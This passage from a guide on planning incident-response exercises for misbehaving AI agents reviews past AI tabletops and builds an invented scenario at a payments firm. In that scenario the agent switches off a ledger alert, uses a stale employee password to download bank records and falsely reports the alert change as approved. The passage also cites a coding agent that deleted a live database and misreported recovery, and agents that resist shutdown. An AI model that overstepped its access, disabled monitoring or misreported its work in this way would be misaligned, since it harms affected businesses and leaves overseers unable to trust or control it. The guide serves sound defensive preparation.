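| The plan names someone who can stop the agent if its owner objects | Tabletop | Whether that person answers the phone and gives the order |
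| Responders change course when the agent gets around their first step | Game | Whether a real agent would act the same way |
| The stop command reaches every running copy | Drill | Whether anyone would have used it in time |
| A researcher's odd report reaches an executive | Functional exercise | Whether staff would take it as seriously on an ordinary day |
| Security, executives and communications staff stop the agent and warn customers | Functional exercise with a shutdown drill | How executives would act with real revenue at stake |
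| The operator and an affected company discover the link between their incidents | Functional exercise with an outsider, or full-scale | How much evidence the companies' lawyers would let them share in a real case |

### Building up from discussion to live tests

Under HSEEP, an organization should work through a series of increasingly complex exercises over several years, each building on the last. Grance and colleagues likewise put training first, then a tabletop, then a functional exercise, and usually leave tests of live systems until after that.

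The main argument for this order is that it finds simple mistakes with little effort. If nobody knows who may stop the agent, a functional exercise will stall within the first hour, and the company will have spent months planning it only to learn what a two-hour conversation would have shown. Participants also get more out of a difficult exercise when they already know their roles. With agents, safety is another reason for this order, because a team that has never talked through the side effects of a shutdown shouldn't try one on a live service.

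The objection is that many organizations never get past the discussion. A tabletop produces a report, a list of improvements and a feeling that the matter has been dealt with. It can also satisfy an auditor. Grance and colleagues describe a NIST requirement that federal agencies exercise or test their incident response at least once a year, so an agency could apparently comply with a tabletop every time. The best-documented AI exercises so far have all been discussions, but this is only weak evidence that organizations stop there, because companies have little reason to publish a failed shutdown drill.

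Both sides have a point, but the objection applies mostly to drills. An expensive functional exercise should wait until the plan makes sense, but there is much less reason to delay a drill of a single stop command if the procedure exists and the team can try it on a copy of the agent that does no important work. Running this drill before the first tabletop would also improve the discussion. If someone claims that stopping the agent would take five minutes, the facilitator can reply that it took 50 last week. The company should also set the date of the first functional exercise before the tabletop, while there is still some enthusiasm for the project.

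### AI exercises so far

In June 2024, CISA held the first US government exercise with industry on AI security incidents, bringing together more than 50 specialists at a Microsoft building in Virginia. Participants included OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the NSA. In four hours, they worked through how they would share information and cooperate during an attack involving an AI system. At a second tabletop later that year, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for such cooperation, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

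These exercises are now mostly of historical interest, since they dealt with attacks on AI systems and predate the agent incidents of 2026, but their objectives are still instructive. One was to "explore the information sharing opportunities" for incidents involving AI. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, a commentary on the first exercise, praised how CISA ran it but called information sharing "too broad of a problem". He wanted to know what specific information each party lacked and what it would gain by taking part. CISA was collecting material for a playbook, though, and an open-ended objective suits that purpose better than it suits a test. Another objective was to examine the companies' own response procedures. But because the scenarios were about attacks, the exercises did not test how a company would handle its own agent going wrong without an attacker.

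In-Q-Tel's exercise, called HAIWIRE, is closer to a card game. A team draws a card describing an AI failure, discusses its response plan, and then draws two to four more cards that make matters worse, revising the plan and rolling a ten-sided die after each. Some complications would suit a rogue-agent exercise well. In one, most of the log entries from around the incident have vanished, and in another the best engineers can't find the cause and want more time and money. The exercise takes only 60 minutes, so almost any team could try it, and Brennen presents it as a way to show people why they should prepare. But the cards are drawn at random, so the team may never face the decision that worries its company most. The failures are also generic, so the exercise doesn't test the company's own agents, contacts or decision rights.

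An event in Washington on 8 April 2025 was closer to a rogue-agent exercise. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, then signs of foreign interference and a hint that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at any intellectual task.

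The institute reported general impressions and did not give the length of the exercise or the number of participants. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. He may be right about a government facing every possible AI crisis, but this is less of a problem for a company with a known set of agents, which can write a containment plan for each. The roles the institute named were all in government, so the exercise left out the people at the lab who would have had to decide whether to stop the model.

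#### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The best-documented exercise about rogue agents is the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which the research organization RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes each run as lasting two hours and requiring no preparation. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

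In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

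The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the US could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation. They also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would be right whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

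Companies face a smaller version of this problem. A team that suspects an outside attacker will try to expel the intruder and may call the police, while one that suspects its own agent needs to find the agent's owner, stop the job and keep a record of what the agent was doing. Preserving logs and isolating an affected machine make sense in both cases. A company could therefore test whether its responders take these steps before they have settled who is responsible.

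Participants in all four runs also wanted to shut down specific systems instead of everything at once, but doubted that the US government could. They wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis. OpenAI's responders had a similar need in July, on a much smaller scale, which gives some support to the RAND finding. That finding is otherwise based on four conversations about an extreme scenario.

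The RAND exercise did not test two important parts of a response: finding the cause and carrying out actions. The organizers revealed the cause at the start of the second turn, and participants only recommended courses of action to the president. A company's exercise should leave the cause for the team to discover. It also needs an operator that can be reached and held responsible, which the RAND scenario lacked.

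RAND has continued the series with a different threat. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on the misuse of AI to create biological weapons and an accidental release that caused a pandemic. The US Army has held an exercise in which an enemy used AI as a weapon. Breaking Defense reports that executives from 14 technology companies and members of US Cyber Command faced attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses, arguably faster than people could respond. Afterwards, Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's main cyber adviser, asked whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation. A company has to answer the same question about its own agents, because it must decide in advance whether software may stop an agent before a person has looked at the alert.

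### Who takes part

Grance and colleagues advise choosing participants who have a role in the plan, and making attendance compulsory where necessary. For a rogue-agent exercise, participants should include at least the agent's owner, the on-call staff, someone who can order the agent stopped, a lawyer, the supplier of the model or platform, and someone outside the organization who would be affected.

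Unlike ordinary cyber exercises, a rogue-agent exercise includes the agent's owner as a participant. Although no one knows the agent better, planners should ask another engineer from the owner's team to help write the scenario. In HSEEP, planners normally don't play, and those who have to do both must be careful not to give the scenario away.

The on-call staff in the exercise should come from the actual rota and include junior people. If the company sends its best incident responder instead, it will learn how that person handles a rogue agent, but not how the staff on duty at other times, such as weekends, would respond.

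The real decision-maker or the real deputy has to play the person who can order a stop. It seems better to include that person in the operational session from the start and have the other executives join later, because the most difficult moment with a rogue agent may be when an engineer asks an executive to halt something valuable on incomplete evidence. Grance and colleagues recommend that executives and operational staff hold separate tabletops at first and then a combined one, because their responsibilities differ. That is sensible for most IT emergencies, but here the separate sessions would leave out the engineer's request.

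A lawyer needs to join the exercise early, not just for the public statement, because responders who rush to wipe a server may destroy evidence that a regulator or an affected company will ask for. Consulting the lawyer may also delay the warning to a victim, and the team should measure that delay. Communications staff can join when the exercise reaches customers or the press.

Suppliers are harder to recruit. If a company rents its model from an AI developer, the developer may hold some of the records and some of the means of stopping the agent, but a large developer is unlikely to send someone to every customer's exercise. A member of the control team can play the supplier, but should answer only as fast and as fully as the support contract promises, because faster or fuller answers would hide one of the most likely delays. In Grance and colleagues' guide, simulators deliver information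 the way the absent organization would.

The affected outsider could be a security manager from a customer or partner company with whom the operator already has a good relationship. HSEEP includes a written "extent of play" agreement that sets out how far each organization will take part, and this agreement is also a good place to cover confidentiality. If no outsider will come, the control team should give the role to someone who doesn't report to anyone in the room. The person in this role must ask what the agent took, when the company first knew, and why nobody called sooner, and an employee may find it hard to ask their own boss these questions.

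## Writing the scenario

Once planners know what to test and who will take part, they need a story that requires those people to make the decisions being tested. Research on training simulators suggests that the problem participants have to solve matters more than props, such as an imitation of the company's alert screen or a recorded news bulletin, though most of the evidence comes from medicine.

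### Realism of surface and of structure

A scenario has surface realism if its materials look authentic, with logs in the right format and an alert that arrives through the usual tool. It has structural realism if participants face the same kind of problem as in a real incident, with ambiguous evidence, too little time, missing information and good reasons to carry on. The decision OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June would fit on a sheet of paper with only three facts: a tool has detected network scanning, the scanning comes from a test of hacking ability, and repeating the test would be expensive.

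*The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* dates the debate about simulators to the 1970s and separates how closely a simulator looks like the real equipment from how closely it works like it. *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation* describes a proposal by Hamstra and colleagues to drop the usual word "fidelity" and ask separately about physical resemblance and fit with the task. For example, *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* describes how teachers use a chicken breast, which doesn't look like a patient but fits the task, for practice in reaching blood vessels with ultrasound.

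*Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 25 randomized trials with 1,987 trainees. Trainees who used lifelike manikins finished the course with modestly better knowledge (by 0.22 standard deviations) and skill (by 0.36) than those who used simple ones. The pooled trials showed no significant benefit for teamwork, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. In the four trials that retested knowledge after three months, the groups no longer differed.

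Lifelike equipment can also make people too sure of themselves. Massoth, Röder and colleagues (2019), in *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence*, randomly assigned 135 medical students to one kind of manikin or the other. Both groups learned about the same amount, and the students with the simple manikin did better at a few steps, such as continuing chest compressions while the defibrillator charged. Yet 41% of the students with the lifelike manikin thought they would handle a resuscitation better than the other group, whom they had never seen at work. (Zeng and colleagues' table seems to credit this trial with better knowledge in the lifelike group, which looks like a mistake.)

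These trials are only indirect evidence for a rogue-agent exercise. The trainees were mostly students and junior doctors learning a fixed procedure, while incident responders have to work out as a group what is happening. A lifelike manikin also breathes and has a pulse, so it improves structure as well as surface. The main reason to put structure first is therefore that people practice the decisions a scenario makes them take. If stopping the agent is obviously right and has no downside, responders won't practice making a hard decision, however realistic the logs are.

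Surface detail still matters in two situations. If an objective is to find something in a log, participants need a realistic log. Glaring errors also harm an exercise. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* gives the example of a virtual-reality user walking through a wall, and a log entry from a server the company retired last year would have much the same effect. Beyond that, extra detail can overload beginners, according to *Simulation-based education in urology*, so a first exercise can use short printed extracts.

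Planners can easily overlook the power relations among the people in the simulation, which *Interprofessional simulation as an enhancement of psychological fidelity* covers under the name "sociological" fidelity. If a real incident would require an engineer to contradict a director at 4 a.m., the scenario should require it too.

### Giving the agent a documented cause

The agent's behavior should be based on a real incident. Two good causes from the 2026 incidents are persistence at a task that may be impossible, as in OpenAI's hacking test, and a very broad reading of a routine instruction, as in the October cases of weakened monitoring. A third cause is success at the wrong goal. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that learns to agree with users because agreement earns high satisfaction scores in training. In a company's exercise,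 this might be an agent that closes support tickets without solving the problems.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe a case from 2025 that is almost a ready-made scenario. A coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a change freeze, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. When questioned, it wrongly reported that the company couldn't restore the earlier data, which delayed the recovery. They conclude that the agent had discovered that deception was a useful strategy. That is hard to establish from the outside, and the false answer about recovery could have been an ordinary mistake. A scenario writer can use the case without settling this, because the responders had to deal with a false answer either way.

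Part of the incident's cause should lie outside the agent. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a safety engineering method that looks for causes throughout a system, including its sensors, its delays and the people in charge. They point out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The outside causes could be a vague instruction, a password in an old script, or an alert that too many accounts can switch off, which participants can find and propose ways to fix.

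If the agent is simply evil, knowing its task doesn't help participants predict its next step. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" never learned why the agents attacked and wanted to better understand a rogue agent's motivations and psychology. An unexplained agent may be a fair test for a government preparing for the unknown. In a company's exercise, it wastes the best source of information, the agent's owner, and leaves the review afterwards with little to recommend except tighter security.

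The control team should know the cause, even though responders in a real incident may never find it. Otherwise its members will invent answers during play that start to contradict each other.

The word "rogue" should not appear in anything participants receive, because it gives away the answer. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, also objects to the word as an anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues.

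### Choosing the type and severity

Several published classifications can help a planner decide how severe the incident should be, but they mostly address larger disasters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incidents into adversarial ones, in which the AI itself works against human control, and accidental ones, which arise from interactions between systems or from people's dependence on them. It also defines three severity classes. Class 0 incidents require no serious restriction of critical infrastructure and no measures beyond a single facility, class 1 incidents require such restrictions, and class 2 incidents involve widespread emergency shutdowns of infrastructure such as power.

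A company's exercise belongs in class 0. The mildest of Gruetzemacher's accidental scenarios is "sub-loss of control" (sub-LOC), in which oversight has weakened but full control is straightforward to regain. The mildest adversarial one is the "nuisance rogue", which may resist shutdown but lacks the ability or access that would make it hard to contain. Sub-LOC is a sensible choice for a team's first exercise, and the nuisance rogue suits a team that has already shown it can stop an ordinary agent.

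The distinction between accidents and adversarial incidents also creates a useful dilemma for responders. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that let work resume quickly after accidents, and for adversarial incidents, measures that stay in place until someone has verified safety. Responders have to choose between these before they know which kind of incident they have.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven warning signs that the agent could visibly show: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift in behavior. One or two are enough for a scenario. Their warning levels, from 0 to 5, are less useful here because they mostly describe how widespread such behavior is across the industry. But level 4 includes cases that combine three or more of the signs, which is a reasonable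 upper limit for a company's scenario.

None of these schemes specifies when a company should escalate an incident to its chief executive. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work. The lack of clear thresholds also affects exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a simulated crisis that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

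A company can avoid this by writing a rough severity scale before the exercise, even if it is only half a page. The incident should start close to a boundary on the scale, where two sensible people could rank it differently, because an event that is obviously at the top would not test the scale. The lowest of the three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to begin. It is called a "deviation" and causes some harm or inconvenience but is not severe enough for the higher degrees.

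### Keeping three explanations open

Participants should be able to attribute the early evidence to an outside attacker, a fault in ordinary software (after an upgrade, for example), or the company's own agent. The writer can check this with a grid that has a row for each clue and a column for each explanation. Every clue in the first third of the exercise should fit at least two explanations.

Real incidents provide suitable clues. According to a passage Moody quotes, OpenAI's agents using the German wiki created an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's but contained one Cyrillic letter. Most people who found such an account would suspect a human impostor.

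False leads need a rule, or participants will feel cheated and stop trusting the control team. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a tabletop about a support agent that changes hotel bookings, has a good rule. Characters' reports can be wrong, but "the narrator never misleads you". Its best false lead comes 45 minutes in, when an engineer notices that the supplier of the agent's model released an update the evening before, and the agent's owner begins drafting a note that blames the supplier. The update is real and everyone in the room is comfortable blaming the supplier, so somebody has to insist on evidence.

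Later, an access log shows that someone used the agent's credential from an unfamiliar address well before the ticket that seemed to have set off the changes. This points to an intruder or a former contractor, so the event may not be a control incident. The scenario still makes a good exercise, but a company that wants to rehearse a control incident has to change the last third of it.

The uncertainty should last only as long as the evidence supports it. If someone asks for the record that settles the matter, the control team should hand it over, even if that happens an hour earlier than planned. Withholding it would punish the behavior the exercise is meant to encourage.

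### A good reason to keep the agent running

The argument for carrying on has to be strong enough that a reasonable executive might accept it for the first hour or two. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed and funded the developer of the troublesome model, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic damage. For a company, the equivalent might be a missed contract deadline, unpaid suppliers or a product launch that the chief executive has already announced.

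The finance team can supply a believable figure for the cost of shutting the agent down. A middle option also helps, such as a pause that costs little at first and more with every hour, because real responders seldom have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down everything. The agent's owner should get the business case for keeping it running in a private briefing and argue it in person. A number on a slide is much easier to ignore than a colleague who will have to explain the delay to customers.

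### An invented example: the payments company

Brackwater Payments is an invented company with 600 employees that pays out card takings to shops and restaurants. Its maintenance agents work overnight from a shared queue of jobs. At 22:00 on Wednesday, one agent starts moving the merchant ledger, which records what the company owes each business, to a new database. The job takes 30 hours, so it should finish at 04:00 on Friday, eight hours before the cut-off for that day's payouts. If it stops for more than eight hours, $38 million will reach 2,300 businesses on Monday instead of Friday, when many of them need it to pay wages.

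An alert compares the totals in the old and new ledgers. If they differ, it pauses the job until a staff member has looked at the difference. Company policy allows only the operations team to change alerts.

The control team also has a page that participants don't see. According to this page, the owner told the agent to finish on time and clear anything that blocked the job. The alert held up the work at 01:03 on Thursday, and the agent treated it as an obstacle. The records then show 140 downloads from the website of the bank that holds the merchants' money, all under the account of an employee on leave. The password for that account was in an old script on the maintenance machine. At 01:52 the alert stopped and the job continued. The page also lists the only accounts and machines the agent can use, and it rules out an outside attacker.

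Three hours of play represent 36 hours of the scenario, from 02:10 on Thursday to 14:10 on Friday. Each inject goes only to the person named, who has to decide whether to tell the others.

| Play time (story time) | What arrives | To whom | Decision it forces | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 (Thu 02:10) | The ledger alert has been off since 01:52. The maintenance account made the change, without a change request | On-call engineer | Routine maintenance or an incident? | Opens an incident, turns the alert back on, tells the security analyst |
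| 0:12 (Thu 02:30) | A bulletin from the database supplier: the new version can raise false alerts about totals | On-call engineer | Close the incident as a software fault? | Checks whether the bulletin applies to this ledger (it does not) and keeps the incident open |
| 0:25 (Thu 03:20) | An hourly report: an account belonging to an employee on leave downloaded 140 statements from the bank between 01:05 and 01:40 | Security analyst | Is there an intruder, and whom to wake? | Suspends the account, saves the records, wakes the incident lead, calls the bank |
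| 0:40 (Thu 04:05) | A private briefing: the job is a fifth done, and a stop of over eight hours will delay the payouts until Monday | Agent's owner | Support a pause or argue against it? | Explains the job, the cost of stopping and what the agent can reach |
| 0:55 (Thu 05:00) | A message from the sales director: the largest customer pays 900 staff out of Friday's money | Head of operations | Stop the job on this evidence? | Decides within 30 minutes of story time and records the reason |
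| 1:10 (Thu 06:15) | If the agent is running: a second alert, on merchants' balances, is off. If only that agent has stopped: another agent has taken the job from the queue | On-call engineer | What exactly has to stop? | Stops every maintenance agent and the queue; a colleague checks that nothing is running |
| 1:25 (Thu 08:40) | The employee on leave remembers opening a suspicious link last week | Incident lead | Declare an outside attack? | Treats it as one possibility and has someone compare the sign-ins with the agents' job records |
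| 1:38 (Thu 10:00) | The agent's summary of the night lists the alert change as approved, with a request number that does not exist | Agent's owner | How far to rely on the summary? | Checks it against records the agent cannot edit and tells the incident lead |
| 1:50 (Thu 11:15), or earlier on request | Job records: every sign-in came from the agent's machine while the alert was holding up the job | Security analyst | Which explanation is now the most likely? | Names the company's agent, checks whether anyone instructed it, looks for other actions |
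| 2:03 (Thu 12:30) | A call from the bank's security manager, who has been trying an out-of-date emergency number since 03:00 | Communications lead | What to tell the bank before the investigation ends? | With the lawyer, confirms where the sign-ins came from, shares the times, names a contact |
| 2:18 (Thu 13:15) | A request to restart within the hour: engineers have corrected the totals and changed the employee's password | Head of operations | Restart, or pay merchants late? | Refuses unless someone can explain the cause and what now prevents a repeat; has merchants warned |
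| 2:38 (Fri 09:15) | A journalist asks whether the company's AI hacked a bank | Communications lead and lawyer | What to confirm and what to leave open? | Publishes the known facts, the open questions and the time of the next update |

The first 11 hours of the story take more than two hours to play, because most of the difficult decisions fall there. The clock then jumps 20 hours. Because the timeline is so compressed, the exercise can show whether the team makes a decision and on what evidence, but not how long people would take to wake up and log in.

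Some injects depend on what the team has done. If it has stopped all the agents and the queue by 06:15, the control team should confirm that nothing is running and move on. Inventing a new escape would teach participants that a thorough stop is pointless. If someone called the bank during the night, its security manager asks a harder question at 12:30, such as where the downloaded files are now. The restart request should arrive when the team has used seven of its eight spare hours. If nobody has stopped the job by 13:15, the control team replaces the request with news that 312 merchants' balances are wrong.

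The expected actions are the ones the writer would accept most readily, but evaluators should also accept a good alternative. For example, at 05:00 the head of operations might decide to let the job run until 06:00 while an engineer watches every step. That is defensible if the engineer can stop the job.

The grid for the main clues looks like this:

| Clue | Outside attacker | Software fault | Company's own agent |
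|---|---|---|---|
| The alert is off | Someone is covering their tracks | The upgrade changed the settings | The alert was delaying the job |
| The absent employee's account downloads statements | Stolen password | An old scheduled download has started again | The agent was looking for figures to explain the difference |
| The employee opened a suspicious link | Strong support | No bearing | No bearing |
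| The sign-ins came from the agent's machine during the hold-up | Possible if the attacker controls that machine | Unlikely | Strong support |

Even the last clue doesn't rule out an attacker who gave the agent hidden instructions, so the expected action includes checking what the agent had read. Participants may also argue that the owner's instruction to clear anything in the way covered the alert, but that argument is harder to make for a colleague's password and a bank's records. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, the incident is accidental and closest to sub-LOC. Of the seven warning signs, it shows unauthorized acquisition of resources and possibly deception, since the agent's summary contains a false approval.

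### The same incident from the bank's side

Most companies are more likely to do business with someone who runs powerful agents than to train such agents themselves, so they also need to rehearse the victim's role. Parnes's complaint that official guidance neglects victims has some merit here, because a victim can't make an operator follow voluntary advice and may not know who the operator is.

The bank in the Brackwater story can play a shorter version in about 75 minutes. Its staff can't stop the agent or inspect its records, so they practice limiting the damage and getting answers from another company.

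| Play time (story time) | What arrives | To whom | Decision it forces | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 (Thu 01:50) | A Brackwater account has downloaded 140 statements in 35 minutes, 90 of them for businesses that are not Brackwater's customers | Security analyst | Block a partner that is due to pay out $38 million on Friday? | Blocks downloads, leaves payments running, saves the records |
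| 0:15 (Thu 03:00) | Brackwater's emergency number does not work, and the account's owner is on leave | Security analyst | Wait until morning? | Tries other contacts, tells the bank's incident lead, treats the password as stolen |
| 0:30 (Thu 08:30) | Brackwater's account manager says it was "probably the migration" | Relationship manager | Restore access? | Keeps the block and asks in writing what used the account and whether it is still running |
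| 0:50 (Thu 12:45) | Brackwater says that one of its AI agents downloaded the statements and that it has stopped | Incident lead and lawyer | Accept this, and what to tell the 90 businesses? | Asks for proof that every copy has stopped and for the location of the files; begins its own notifications |

The third inject is the most instructive because the account manager is friendly, has no reason to lie and is partly right, but hasn't looked at any evidence. A bank that restores access on his word is relying on the operator's first guess. The last inject raises a similar problem, since OpenAI's staff mistakenly reported a complete shutdown in July.

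If both companies are willing, they can run the two versions on the same day and make real phone calls to each other. Each should probably run its version alone first, so that it can find embarrassing mistakes, such as an out-of-date emergency number, without the partner watching.

### Faults that a trial run exposes

A trial run needs four or five colleagues who won't take part in the real exercise, and can be done without props. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, so even experienced designers should expect to rewrite. The writer should mostly keep quiet and watch for points where people stop talking.

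Discussion in a trial run often stops early because an inject has only one right answer. The players agree within a minute, or the facilitator keeps steering them toward the action in the last column. The usual fix is to strengthen the case for the alternative, for instance by making the database bulletin apply to some of the company's ledgers. If the writer can't think of a reasonable argument for the second option, the inject should be cut because it only gives the players an instruction.

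Clues that give away the culprit are harder for the writer to notice, because the writer already knows who did it. After each inject, the trial players can privately write down how likely they consider each of the three explanations. If most of them are sure by 03:20 on Thursday that it was the agent, the early clues are too strong. The exercise's title may also give too much away, and "overnight operations exercise" reveals less than "AI incident exercise". When a company repeats the exercise, staff learn that the agent always did it. One remedy is to keep the opening but change the cause, so that the second time an attacker really did get in through the employee's suspicious link.

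If the scenario gives the agent impossible powers, such as entering any system and foreseeing every response, players in trial runs stop making plans and say the agent would just get around them. An engineer who knows the company's real agents should check each step against the access those agents have. The company is preparing for incidents with its own agents, so a step doesn't belong in the scenario just because some very capable agent elsewhere could plausibly do it. For example, a maintenance agent that has never had access to the telephone system shouldn't suddenly start imitating the chief executive's voice.

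If stopping the agent has no consequences, the trial players will halt it at 02:10 and spend the rest of the session waiting for the writer to come up with new events. They may be right to halt it. Before adding a bigger penalty, the writer should ask them what they thought a stop would break. If they never considered it, they learned too late why the job mattered to the business, and the owner's briefing should come earlier. If they knew about the payouts and stopped the job anyway, either the consequences were too minor or the eight spare hours made a short pause too easy.

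## Deciding what the agent does during play

An event list covers what participants will learn and when, but its writer can't anticipate everything they will do. At Brackwater Payments, the on-call engineer might cut the maintenance machine off from the network at 02:20, which the writer hadn't considered. The organization then needs a way to decide what the agent does next and whether it succeeds. It can use a script, a human red team, a language model that describes its moves in text, or a real agent in an isolated copy of the company's systems. For most companies, the best choice for now is probably a small human team that starts from a script and uses a model for suggestions.

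### Scripts and human red teams

With a script, the writer decides the agent's actions in advance, and the control team releases evidence of them at set times. The script can branch to cover the team's most likely responses, as in the Brackwater event list, where the 06:15 inject depends on whether the agent is still running. One person can run a scripted agent, and every team faces the same one, so a company can compare its night shift with its day shift.

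In a branching script, five yes-or-no decisions produce 32 paths, so writers tend to make the paths rejoin. Participants eventually notice that the agent does much the same thing whatever they try. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) likens the predetermined outcomes of simple decision games to a Choose Your Own Adventure story. A script can also make the team's response look more effective than it would be in a real incident. For example, it may specify that suspending an account ends the downloads, even if a real agent would have had another account to use.

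Some exercises describe an adaptive opponent but don't play out its moves. In the US Army's exercise with technology executives, the organizers didn't simulate the AI attacks move by move, according to Breaking Defense. Each executive offered suggestions, and officers and officials asked questions. This suited a policy discussion, but nobody found out whether a suggested defense would have survived the attacker's next move.

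A human red team can choose the agent's moves in response to what participants do. Two or three people are enough for a company's exercise, and one of them should know the company's agents well. They start with the agent's task and a list of the accounts and machines it can use. Every ten minutes or so, the control team tells them what the agent would have noticed, such as a rejected password, but not what participants are saying to each other. The red team then writes down the agent's next move and the reason for it. This approach requires skilled people for the day of the exercise and perhaps another day of preparation.

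The main risk is that the people playing the agent will try to beat the security team. Brackwater's agent is only trying to finish a migration, but a professional hacker playing it will probably steal more and hide better than that task requires. Asking players to explain how their moves follow from the agent's task helps to prevent this. People also work more slowly than software, so the red team should be able to submit a batch of actions as one move, such as trying one password on every machine on the list.

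### Settling whether a move works

The control team should adjudicate the agent's moves, because a red team that judges its own moves will tend to find that they succeed. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) summarizes the usual methods from a US Naval War College handbook. In rigid adjudication, the designers' preset rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, experts use their judgment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator can change or overrule.

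Suppose Brackwater's head of operations orders a stop. At 05:20 the on-call engineer halts the agent moving the ledger but leaves the job queue running. The red team says a second maintenance agent takes over the job.

Fixed rules might say that an unfinished job returns to the queue after 15 minutes and that a free agent takes it if a six-sided die lands on one to five. The control team rolls a four, so the migration resumes at 05:35 and participants learn of it at 06:15. Anyone can check this ruling, and another team would get the same odds, but the rules cover only situations their author thought of.

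Under expert judgment, the control team asks an engineer who has worked on such migrations. She says a new agent would find a half-copied table and spend at least an hour checking it, so by 06:15 it has the job but hasn't moved any data. This result is more realistic if she is right. But another engineer might have ruled differently, and participants who dislike the result may suspect her of favoring one side.

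In the mixed method, the job again resumes at 05:35 because of the die roll. But the participants had asked a colleague to watch the queue, which the rules don't mention, so the lead adjudicator rules that the second agent starts and that the colleague notices within five minutes. The mixed method seems the best default for a company because the team gets credit for a sensible precaution, and most of the result still comes from rules that everyone accepted beforehand.

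If the experts disagree, they can each estimate the chance of success. *Thumb on the scale* describes a version by the wargame designer Mouat in which everyone estimates independently and reveals their figures at the same time, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. If three engineers write down 40, 70 and 80 percent, the control team could take the middle figure and roll dice to decide whether the action succeeds.

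The handbook also distinguishes open adjudication, with the players present, from closed adjudication, without them. A rogue-agent exercise mostly needs closed adjudication, because openly debating what the second agent does would reveal the culprit. A German military handbook says rulings should be quick, consistent and transparent, but transparency is difficult when the reasons are secret. The control team can log each ruling with its reason and show participants the log afterwards.

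### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week US military exercise that cost $250 million, is the standard cautionary example of controllers overruling the adversary. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) is the fullest account. Congress had ordered the exercise, and U.S. Joint Forces Command used it to assess a concept for fast, decisive wars. It involved 13,500 service members, some in computer simulations and some in live maneuvers. A blue team of 350 people played the US forces of 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a red team of 90 that played an unnamed adversary in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised "free play" and said that the red team could win.

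The blue team began with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. When the US fleet came within range, he fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives attacked the ships. Van Riper said the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes". It overwhelmed the fleet's defenses and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

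Real troops were waiting to carry out a landing that depended on the fleet, so Kernan had the controllers refloat the ships. Van Riper gives more detail in his own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon later released in part (National Security Archive, 2024). A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the damage to each ship, but the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they based this number on the "minimal ships needed" for the blue force to continue.

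Later interventions probably damaged the test more than the refloating did, though the refloating is better known. The controllers banned the red team from shooting at troop transports, ordered it to put its air defenses in the open where the blue team could destroy them, and refused to let it use chemical weapons. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to his chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser. On 5 August, the blue team could not gather enough strength to take four islands, so the controllers told the red team to script the surrender of two of them.

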